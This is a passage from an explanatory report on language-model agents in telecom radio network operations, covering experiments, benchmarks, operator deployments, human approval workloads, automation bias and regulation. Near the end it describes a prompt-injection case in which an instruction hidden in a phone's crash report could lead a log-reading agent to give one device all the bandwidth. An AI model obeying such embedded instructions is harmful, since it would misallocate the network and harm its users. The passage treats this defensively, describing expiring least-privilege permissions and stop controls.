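The surrounding software also limits the number of rounds, for example to five, even if the model asks for more evidence.

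For the test, the researchers set up two indoor cells with overlapping coverage and deliberately gave them poor handover settings. A robot dog with a 5G connection then walked across the boundary while sending live video. Without the agent, the connection switched back and forth between the cells, and the video's frame rate fluctuated for about 35 seconds. In a second run, the agent identified these "ping-pong" handovers and recommended raising both the offset and the hysteresis from 2 to 4 dB, and the waiting time from 100 to 320 milliseconds. After an engineer approved the change, the video was much steadier.

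This experiment shows that the parts work together on real hardware, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the diagnosis. The researchers knew the fault in advance, made one run with the agent and one without, and used a single moving device. The run without the agent left the fault in place, so any sensible correction would have looked good by comparison. A simple rule that lengthens the waiting time when phones switch back and forth between cells might have done as well. The experiment also did not include a healthy network, where the right answer is to change nothing, or a second fault with similar symptoms.

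The remedy could also harm faster users, a problem that a walking robot would not reveal. The old settings required a neighbouring cell to be 4 dB stronger for 100 milliseconds before a handover, and the new ones require 8 dB for 320 milliseconds. The car in the earlier handover example would change cells about 47 metres later, when the new cell was already 9 dB stronger.

The published account contains three discrepancies:

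- The agent attributes the handovers to signal differences of less than 1 dB, but an offset and hysteresis of 2 dB each should prevent any handover below 4 dB, unless other offsets were active.
- The engineer approves values of 4 dB, 4 dB and 320 milliseconds, while the text describing the update gives 6, 4 and 3.
- The agent's last message states that behaviour "is expected to stabilize", and the cycle stops there without a new measurement.

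Ngo and colleagues describe the dialogue as simplified, and the second set of values may be in the equipment's internal codes, so the system may have worked correctly. On a live network, an engineer would need to clear up all three before trusting the change.

### Should an agent run the radio network?

In *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN*, Gajjar and Shah (2026) argue that language models should coordinate the whole radio network. They would keep the specialised models for tilt, scheduling and forecasting, but as tools that an agent calls and supervises.

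The best argument for language-model agents is that they could diagnose faults whose cause does not appear in radio measurements. For example, a cell might start losing data because a new software version is incompatible with another supplier's equipment. A model trained on signal strength cannot find the cause, and a conventional SON function can only raise an alarm. An agent could find the incompatibility by comparing the error logs with both suppliers' release notes. It could also take over part of the work of translating business goals into thresholds and reward functions, which engineers have to do by hand.

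Gajjar and Shah also argue that specialised models work against one another without a central agent. This argument is weaker because the coordinators in 3GPP's standard already handle many conflicts with priorities and rules.

Their experiment compared ways of giving an agent the logs it needed to check Open RAN equipment against standard test cases. When the researchers put all the logs into the model's input, it produced no correct results. With a general-purpose interface for fetching logs, the results were accurate, but the model used more than 1.6 million tokens, the word fragments that it processes. An interface designed for telecoms data kept the accuracy and cut the number of tokens by about 81%. These results matter for running costs, but they come from equipment testing and do not show that an agent can coordinate a live network.

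Zhang and colleagues offer the main alternative to this proposal, though they were not replying to it. They separate the right to propose a change from "commit authority", the right to approve it for the live network. The agent must submit a document that software can check, stating the evidence, the equipment affected, the expected result and the conditions for rollback. Verifiers check it against the operator's policies, safety rules and permissions, and return it with reasons if it fails. Existing controllers apply approved changes in stages, monitor them and reverse them if necessary. A final record links the original request to the checks, the approval and the outcome.

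The strongest reason for this separation is that a model can give a convincing explanation for an unsafe change. A change that looks correct in the radio network may break a service that depends on another part of the network. Checks outside the model also keep working if the model is wrong or the operator replaces it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* supports a similar division, in which tools determine the network's state and the language model organises the work.

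Gajjar and Shah accept much of this. They would treat the model's outputs as proposals, check them against formal rules and 3GPP standards, and try them in a digital twin first. They differ mostly on speed. They want small language models in the near-real-time controller to rewrite the reward functions and operating limits of fast controllers, in loops of ten milliseconds to one second. One second is too short for a staged release. A controller with a new reward function also needs retesting, just as a retrained one does.

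Separation is the better-supported position for now, but it has drawbacks. A verifier enforces only the rules someone has written, so a harmful change that breaks no rule can pass. Human approval also takes time, and an engineer who receives hundreds of proposals a day may stop reading them carefully.

### What the benchmarks show

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the equipment maker Huawei, is the most demanding of the recent telecoms tests. Agents had to diagnose faults by sending commands to network devices, and the test system replied with output recorded from real equipment. In 126 tasks they had to name the faulty device, the affected part and the cause. In another 108 they had to reconstruct the route that traffic takes through the network. Human experts took 40 to 60 minutes per task.

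| Agent and model | Root cause correct (%) | Experts' diagnostic steps completed, root-cause tasks (%) | Route correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 47.6 | 51.6 | 88.0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9 | 26.8 | 32.4 |
| HermesAgent with Qwen3.7-Max | 25.4 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| HermesAgent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.5 | 41.1 | 26.9 |
| Human experts | 81.0 | Not reported | 96.3 |

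The best agent found the root cause in 60 tasks, but in 47 of these it skipped at least one check that the experts considered necessary. Some of those 47 answers may have been lucky guesses. Others may have been based on evidence from different commands, which did not count because each task was scored against only one set.

None of the four agents solved more than about 11% of the 28 tasks in which someone had shut down one or more network ports, although these faults sound simple. The tasks had 60 such ports in all, and an answer counted only if it was complete, so the agents may have found one port and stopped looking. Repairing only that port would leave the network broken.

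In 19 tasks, the best agent's accuracy fell from 74% when one command revealed the fault to 37% when only indirect evidence was available. Claude Code scored 74% in both versions. More computing did not guarantee better results, since Claude Code used more than five times as many tokens as Codex on root causes and solved fewer tasks.

CTBench covers little of the radio network and does not let agents repair anything. Developers have also released newer models since the test, so today's best agents may score higher.

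*TelcoAgent-Bench* (Bariah, Mefgouda and colleagues, 2026) tested only small models, of up to eight billion parameters, on radio problems such as coverage holes and ping-pong handovers. The models had to call the right tools in the right order and then summarise the case. The best one followed the exact sequence in 30% of cases. A well-written summary is poor evidence that an agent did the work properly, because Llama-3-8B never followed the exact sequence in English, yet its summaries scored 0.87 for similarity to the reference, where 1 means the same meaning.

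The reference sequences are not always a good guide to diagnosis. The sequence for ping-pong includes checking the handover success rate, which ping-pong does not lower.

Writing configurations seems to be harder for models than answering questions. In GSMA's tests from late 2025, every model scored low at turning an intent into a configuration. A specialised model can still do well on a narrow task. AT&T's chief data officer, quoted by IEEE ComSoc, said the operator's tuned model, with only four billion parameters, beat GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 at diagnosing faults from logs. Open Telco AI lists 16,866 questions in the published test suite, and 10,000 of them are multiple-choice questions on telecoms standards, so a high total score may reflect knowledge of the standards more than skill at running a network.

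*NetConfArena* (2026) comes closer to operational work because agents configure a test network and receive feedback on how it behaves. After 3,840 attempts at 480 tasks, the researchers concluded that agents had difficulty following the specification and completing the whole loop reliably, as well as writing the commands.

### What operators have put into service

Agents that only advise have the longest record, but mostly outside cellular networks. Zhang and colleagues list two in production. NetAssistant turns engineers' questions about a data centre into predefined diagnostic checks, and BiAn ranks the devices most likely to have caused a failure in Alibaba Cloud's network. People decide what to do with the results. AT&T's log model also only advises, but its benchmark score is not evidence that engineers use it in daily operations.

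Some agents can act after a check or an approval. Confucius, which Zhang and colleagues also list as a production system, has run for two years and supports more than 60 applications. It assembles workflows from existing procedures and verifies them before any step that could change the network. Among mobile operators, Deutsche Telekom requires people to approve critical changes, so less critical ones could go ahead without approval.

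There is much less evidence for agents that act alone. Operators let SON functions change live networks without approval, as T-Mobile does with antenna tilt, but those functions have a narrow task and a fixed set of actions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet justify giving language-model agents full authority over operational networks. Xu, Wang and Liu's agents chose antenna settings without human involvement, but only in simulation. In March 2026, GSMA opened a testbed where its members could try agents before connecting them to live networks (GSMA, 2026).

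#### NGMN's roadmap

NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), which the operators' alliance published in August, places most operators at level 2 or 3 on TM Forum's scale. They hope to reach level 4 "over the next few years", starting with the tasks that promise the best return. The roadmap gives no dates for its three phases:

1. Agents make recommendations or work under supervision.
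2. Agents act alone within a bounded task, such as energy saving or fault handling.
3. Several agents work together across the radio network, the core network and other areas.

NGMN expects agents to build on existing automation. In its radio network example, one agent receives a goal and passes tasks to specialised agents, which can use proven rApps and controllers as tools. If a proposed change conflicts with energy saving, a higher-level agent weighs the two goals. Operators can give an agent more autonomy if it performs well over time, so they might first run a system capable of level 4 under level 3 supervision.

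According to NGMN, agents from different suppliers have no widely adopted common language for telecoms tasks, and true autonomy across suppliers is impossible without one. NGMN also says the industry has not settled how engineers should receive warnings from agents and override them, or how to certify an agent. Certification is especially difficult if the agent keeps learning, because it may later fail a test it once passed.

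Operators are similarly cautious. In NGMN's announcement, Laurent Leboucher, Orange's technology chief, calls for guardrails that involve people when needed, and adds that operators "will have to take controlled risks". Luke Ibbetson, Vodafone's head of research and development, says level 4 depends on security, explainability and appropriate human oversight. Guangyi Liu of China Mobile wants shared test environments and evidence of how agents behave. None of the three describes agents already in service.

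### Typical failures and the checks that catch them

The table uses invented examples in which an agent investigates ping-pong between two cells.

| Failure | Example | Check that catches it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or outdated fact | The proposal gives the current offset as 2 dB, but the cell uses 5 dB | Software compares every cell, setting and measurement with current records | A correct fact that has nothing to do with the fault |
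| Plausible but wrong cause | The agent blames the offset, but a damaged cable has weakened one cell | A test that separates the possible causes, then a trial on a few cells | A second fault with the same symptoms |
| Change outside the permitted scope | The agent also changes a cell that serves a hospital | Limits on cells, actions and values, enforced outside the model | A harmful value within the limits |

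*WirelessOpsAgent* (2026) describes an agent designed to address the first failure. It ties the critical fields of each proposed action to evidence from the network, corrects any fields that do not match and allows the action only after checking it again. Software could check the agent's reasoning in a similar way. Applying the handover rule to Net Analyzer's logged signal difference of less than 1 dB would show that the stated settings should not have triggered a handover. Comparing the values written to the base station with those the engineer approved would reveal the other discrepancy.

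The hardest failure to catch is when the agent misidentifies the cause of a problem, because every fact in its proposal may still be true. Asking it to explain again does not help much, since it can produce another fluent account of the same mistake. The engineer needs to check evidence that would differ between the possible causes. For instance, a damaged cable would make even phones close to the mast report a weak signal, which a bad handover offset would not explain. The trial should then measure both ping-pong and late handovers, so that a change that fixes one by causing the other does not count as a success.

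Software can limit what a model changes without understanding the fault. *An LLM-Driven Traffic-Control xApp for Dynamic 5G RAN Intents* (2026) describes three checks on a model that configures how a base station queues data. The output must have the right format, and the software discards any action that is not on an approved list and moves any number outside a set range to the nearest limit. The longest acceptable queueing delay, for example, must be between 5 and 100 milliseconds. If the configuration is still invalid, the software loads a default one. If the model proposes a delay of 500 milliseconds, the software changes it to 100, but the original number may reflect a misunderstanding that also affects the other settings. For changes to handover or tilt, rejecting the whole proposal would be safer.

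Limits outside the model also help against deliberate attacks. Gajjar and Shah describe how an attacker could hide an instruction, such as to give one device all the available bandwidth, in a phone's crash report. An agent that reads the report as part of a log might obey the instruction. NGMN recommends giving each agent only the permissions it needs for the current task and letting them expire automatically, so that a deceived agent can do less damage.

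NGMN also wants a stop control that engineers can use at any time and that triggers automatically when a KPI crosses a set threshold. The control must shut the agent down in an orderly way and save the logs. An abrupt stop halfway through a handover change could leave two neighbouring cells with mismatched offsets.

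## What people still decide, and who answers when the network fails

A stop control helps only if someone on duty overnight has the authority to use it without a manager's approval. Operators have to decide in advance who has that authority, along with several other matters they cannot leave to the software.

### The decisions that stay with people

| Decision | Why a person has to take it |
|---|---|
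| Goals and their weights | Measurements show how each choice affects different users, but not whose service should come first |
| Limits on each function | A controller that misjudges a situation may also misjudge the risk of acting in it, so its limits have to come from outside |
| High-impact changes | Rollback cannot undo some kinds of harm, such as a failed emergency call |
| Exceptions | Past data contain few similar cases, and the deciding facts may not be in the network's records |
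| Stopping a function | A controller with a badly chosen reward can score well while users lose service |

Goals and limits change rarely, so an operator can review them every few months and consult emergency services and large customers first. The need for an exception or a stop arises without warning, so someone has to be on shift to decide.

The right way to switch a function off also depends on the function. When engineers stop a tilt controller, the antennas can stay at their current tilt. When they stop an energy-saving function, the cells it put to sleep have to be turned back on, or they will still be off during the morning rush. If engineers stop outage compensation while a cell is down, the neighbouring cells should keep their extended coverage until someone decides otherwise. The operator should document the state intended after each function is switched off, and test it.

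### Three ways to approve changes

An operator can require engineers to approve every change or only risky ones, or it can let functions act on their own and alert an engineer when something looks wrong. Approving every change suits a new function that acts slowly, such as one that adjusts antenna tilt once a week. It also produces a record of how often engineers disagree with the software, but it takes time.

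As an invented example, suppose a network's functions propose 1,200 changes a day, 12 of them harmful. Four engineers each have six hours for reviews, or 1,440 minutes in total. A proper check of the cell's history, its neighbours and recent alarms takes ten minutes and catches 80% of harmful changes, while a quick look catches 20%.

| Approach | Changes checked beforehand | Time for each | Harmful changes stopped | Harmful changes that reach the network |
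|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 1,200 | 72 seconds | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Approve the riskiest 12% | 144 | 10 minutes | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Supervise by exception | None | – | 0 | 12, until monitoring reveals them |

When engineers have to approve every change, the review becomes a formality, because 72 seconds is enough to confirm that a form is complete and little else. This approach still looks the most careful on paper, since every change has an engineer's name beside it.

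The second row assumes that the rule for choosing risky changes sends nine of the 12 harmful ones to the engineers. If it sent only three, the engineers would stop 2.4 of them, no more than they would by glancing at every change. A random choice of 144 changes would include one or two harmful ones, so the rule has to be about twice as good as chance to be worth using.

T-Mobile made 11,000 automatic adjustments during the 39 days of the 2026 World Cup, or about 280 a day. Checking each one for ten minutes would have taken 47 hours of work a day.

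Delay makes reviews useless even before the team is overloaded. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from proposal to decision is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of reviews an engineer can complete per hour and λ is the number of proposals that arrive per hour. With ten-minute reviews, μ is 6. If three proposals arrive per hour, the average time is 20 minutes, which is too long for a proposal to switch off a cell for the next 15 minutes. The average rises to one hour if five proposals arrive per hour, and to three hours and 20 minutes if 5.7 arrive.

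People can approve a type of change once, with limits on where and how often the software may make it, instead of reviewing every change. At AT&T, spending one minute on each of Chroma's 972,436 recommendations would have taken more than 16,000 hours, whereas the company's engineers could rate 419 types of change.

Supervision by exception suits changes that are frequent, small and easy to reverse. It needs a list of events that bring in an engineer, such as a KPI outside its range, missing measurements or a function that keeps reversing its own changes. Its weakness is that it misses harm the monitored figures do not show, such as one street losing coverage while the average speed rises.

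An operator can test whether its reviews still work by adding proposals it knows to be harmful and blocking them from reaching the network. If engineers approve 15 out of 20, the review catches a quarter of such errors. Approval times are a simpler warning sign, since an engineer who approves a tilt change in four seconds can't have checked it.

### What a level 4 claim covers

When operators announce autonomy level 4, they mean something close to supervision by exception. *Operator-Controlled 6G* (Soldani, 2026), written for Rakuten Mobile, describes AI agents that act "without per-action human approval" while people handle policy and exceptions. Telecoms Tech News points out that TM Forum's scale restricts level 4 to "select scenarios". Each level 4 claim therefore covers one task in one part of the network.

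The evidence behind a rating also varies. TM Forum first offered operators an evaluation tool, which Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* describes as a self-assessment. In 2025 TM Forum added a validation service, which its *DTW Ignite* (2025) presents as an independent audit of the tool's results. Only evaluators who have completed TM Forum's training can submit an assessment, and all 13 companies that had taken it by then were TM Forum members. This validation is stronger evidence than a self-assessment, but weaker than an inspection by a body with no stake in the industry's progress. In March 2026, TM Forum (2026) announced that CAICT, a Chinese government think-tank, would assess operators in China on their live networks.

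The table shows what some recent ratings cover. The details come from Telecoms Tech News for NBN Co, Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum*, TelecomTV's *Thai telco True boasts level 4 automation*, GSMA's *Making autonomous networks real* (2026) for Vodafone, and TM Forum for Telefónica Vivo.

| Operator | Work covered | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
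| NBN Co, Australia | Service assurance for one fixed wireless service | 4.0 | TM Forum validation |
| TDC NET, Denmark | Energy saving in the radio network | 4 | TM Forum validation |
| True, Thailand | Two processes | 4.0 | TM Forum validation |
| Telefónica Vivo, Brazil | Planning and building the transmission network | 4 | Announced with the validation service |
| Vodafone | Handling faults and incidents across the network | 3.4 | Assessment with the consultancy Capgemini, using TM Forum's method |

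NBN Co's system deals with atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and disrupts fixed wireless service. An AI agent predicts the disruption, finds the cause, applies a fix and rolls it back if necessary. According to Ericsson, which supplied the system, no person intervenes "in the standard operational flow". People still set the objective and handle anything outside that flow, so a buyer should ask how often they have to step in and who is on call to do so.

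Telecoms Tech News reports that none of the 50 operators tracked by the research firm TeckNexus has removed the human reviewer from exception handling. In June 2026, TM Forum reported 40 validations for 17 operators, but only 21% of respondents to its survey placed their operations as a whole at level 3 or above.

An autonomy rating measures how work is divided between people and machines, not how well the network runs. TM Forum's *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics* reports a discussion in which participants wanted level 4 claims backed by evidence such as shorter repair times. In Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026), China Mobile reports steep cuts in repair times and maintenance costs, but these are the operator's own figures.

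Staff who have done the work can be less confident than the announcements suggest. In TelecomTV's *Rakuten Symphony on the real journey to Level 4 autonomy* (2026), Gaurav Jain, a vice-president at Rakuten Symphony, describes bringing Rakuten Mobile's network operations centre to level 4. Jain says the result still causes "a lot of apprehension" inside the company, partly because the models consume so many tokens. Jain also describes the available models as "only up to 80%", apparently meaning their accuracy.

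### Trusting a system that is usually right

Reviewers stay alert when a model is wrong one time in five, but they become less alert as it improves. An engineer who reviews 30 proposals a day, of which 0.5% are harmful, sees a harmful one about once every seven working days. Approving each proposal is nearly always right and takes less effort than checking it.

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated aids "automation bias". *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that it did not report, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. An engineer in an operations centre usually has more time than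 a pilot, which should help, but also has far more cells to watch. A silent outage is also the kind of event that an aid fails to report.

Engineers can also lose their skills gradually. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate, but removes the daily practice that made people good at them. Automatic systems usually fail in abnormal situations, so the person taking over needs more skill than before. Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument applies closely to radio networks. An engineer who has not tuned a handover boundary for three years may have to do so during a storm, with half the usual measurements missing.

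Practice can slow this loss. Engineers could tune a few districts by hand in a simulator each month, or take over compensation during a planned outage, when they can restore the site if they make a mistake. The operator has to pay engineers for work the software could do faster, so practice time is easy to cut from the budget.

Explanations can make over-trust worse, even though they are a common remedy for it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people solve tasks with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and did not improve the results that people and the system achieved together. The same could happen in a network if people trusted the Net Analyzer agent's fluent but inconsistent account of ping-pong handovers.

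An explanation is more useful when it includes a prediction that could prove wrong, such as "Ping-pong will fall from 15% to below 5% within two days, and late handovers will stay below 1%." An engineer can check that, but not a vague statement like "The boundary is unstable." After a few months, the operator can count how many of the software's predictions came true.

### People cause outages too

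Human control also fails. Auric found thousands of poor settings that AT&T's engineers had left behind after earlier trials, and tired people make mistakes that software does not. The best-documented case is AT&T's outage of 22 February 2024. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, published its investigation as *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024).

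At 2:42 a.m., during routine maintenance, an AT&T employee added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the live network to expand capacity. Other equipment passed the error on, and three minutes later an automatic protection mode disconnected every device on AT&T's mobile network from voice and 5G data services. The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million calls, over 25,000 of them to the emergency number 911.

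Engineers needed almost two hours to roll back the change. All the phones then tried to register again at once and overwhelmed the registration systems, so full service took at least 12 hours to return.

The fault was in the core network, and the FCC's account does not involve a learned controller. But an automatic function also needs the controls that were missing, and the last column applies them to a SON function.

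| Missing control | What happened at AT&T | Equivalent for a SON function |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Nobody reviewed the configuration, although AT&T's procedures required it | A second engineer reviews goals, limits and new versions |
| Proof of approval before loading | A second employee loaded the change without it | The management system refuses changes that lack a valid approval |
| Realistic laboratory tests | Tests did not reveal the error or its wider effects | Tests include wrong settings and failed neighbours |
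| Test after installation | Any tests failed to detect the fault | Software checks KPIs within minutes of a change |
| Containment | Other equipment passed the error on | A cap on how many cells can change at once |
| Capacity to recover | Registration systems could not handle the rush | Cells return to service in stages |

The AT&T outage shows that people make serious mistakes, but it does not show that networks would be safer without them. The FCC found that an employee's error was the direct cause and that another person's review should have caught it. An automatic safeguard meant to prevent worse damage then turned the error into a nationwide outage. The best remedy uses both people and software. AT&T has since adopted procedures that prevent maintenance from starting until the required peer reviews are confirmed complete.

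The case also shows a weakness in requiring human approval only for risky changes. The change involved a single piece of equipment on an ordinary maintenance night, so a rule that counted the cells or devices changed would have classed it as minor. A better rule would be based on how far a fault could spread and how long recovery would take.

To decide whether people or software are safer at a given job, an operator would have to compare the service lost per thousand changes of the same kind made by each. It can calculate those rates from its own change records, but not from a single investigation.

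In November 2024, the FCC followed up with *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement*, a notice listing practices that could have prevented or limited the outage, including a written plan for reversing each change and tests before and after it. Most of the industry had known of these practices for about a decade, so the failure was in not enforcing them.

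### What the law requires

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes extra duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI intended as a "safety component" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. These duties include ensuring that people can oversee, override and stop the system. The Act also specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

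Most SON functions probably fall outside that category. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. It excludes systems that serve only purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give network optimisation and network load prediction as examples with no direct safety function.

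According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, the category also requires that the authorities have designated the organisation using the system as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one operator and not at another.

Outage compensation is harder to classify. A supplier that sells it to improve coverage can argue that it only optimises service, but selling it to keep emergency calls working is closer to giving it a safety purpose. The draft makes a similarly fine distinction in its examples from electricity grids. Anomaly-detection software is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown, but not if it detects anomalies for a human operator to check.

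The guidelines may also change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) describes them as non-binding, and the Commission published the draft before the amended definition became law.

The duties for this category now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). McCann FitzGerald notes that systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. An operator whose controller retrains every month will need advice on which updates count as a significant change.

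#### Security and emergency calls

Duties that do not mention AI matter more to most operators. The EU's NIS2 directive (2022) covers attacks and other events that disrupt a service. It requires telecoms operators to take measures to manage risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers, and makes senior management responsible for approving and overseeing those measures. After a significant incident, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The European Electronic Communications Code (2018) requires member states to ensure that voice providers take all necessary measures to keep access to emergency services uninterrupted. Each country implements both directives through its own laws, so the details vary.

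In the United States, the FCC's rules as of July 2024 required a mobile operator to report an outage of at least 30 minutes if it could affect 900,000 user-minutes of calls or a 911 call centre. The operator had two hours from discovering the outage to notify the FCC, 72 hours for an initial report and 30 days for a final one. It also had to tell affected call centres as soon as possible.

A half-hour outage must affect 30,000 people to reach the threshold of 900,000 user-minutes. An energy-saving function that leaves 1,000 football supporters with poor service for 15 minutes accounts for only 15,000. The regulator would therefore never hear about much of the harm from a badly tuned function, so the operator has to look for it.

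The AT&T investigation also found that a faulty network can be worse for emergency calls than no network. A phone without normal service can usually call 911 through any network it can reach. During the outage, phones that attached to another operator's network could call 911, but those that attached to AT&T's could not. Operators should therefore be able to stop cells from transmitting when they cannot carry emergency calls, so that phones look for another network. An automatic function set to maximise coverage would keep those cells transmitting.

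### When a supplier's model causes the harm

If a supplier's tilt controller causes a coverage gap and an emergency call fails, the regulator will turn to the operator first, because the company that provides the service is responsible for keeping the network secure and emergency calls available. The FCC attributed every factor in the 2024 outage to AT&T and referred the case to its enforcement staff. A later FCC notice advises operators to ensure that suppliers' staff follow the operator's procedures in critical facilities. The same reasoning applies to suppliers' software, although the notice does not mention it.

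Whether the operator can recover its losses from the supplier depends mainly on their contract, which may cap the amount or exclude lost revenue. Three versions of the tilt example show why the terms need to be specific:

- The controller tilted the antenna beyond the permitted range. This is a defect in the supplier's product.
- The controller stayed within the range, but the operator had set the same range for every cell, including the only one covering that road. The operator chose the limit and would find it hard to blame the supplier.
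- The controller stayed within the range but behaved differently after an update that the supplier had not announced. The answer depends on whether the contract required notice and new tests.

An injured person may have a separate claim. The EU's new product liability directive (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury and damage to private property without proving that the manufacturer was negligent, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive does not cover an operator's lost revenue.

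Under the AI Act, the purpose a supplier states for a system largely determines whether it is high-risk. If an operator gives an optimisation tool a new purpose that makes it high-risk, the operator takes on a provider's duties, which normally fall on the supplier.

All these claims depend on evidence. Soldani complains that operators run their networks on suppliers' AI that they "cannot audit". Rakuten sells an alternative, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but an operator without access to a model's records will struggle to prove that the model was at fault. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much autonomy an operator can safely give an agent if it cannot prove what the agent did and why. In September 2026, TM Forum urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions, as Daws (2026) reports in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms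 AI agents*.

The operator should therefore keep its own copy of the records instead of relying on the supplier's. The records should show the model's version and inputs, which limits applied at the time, who approved those limits, and when the engineers on duty first received a warning.
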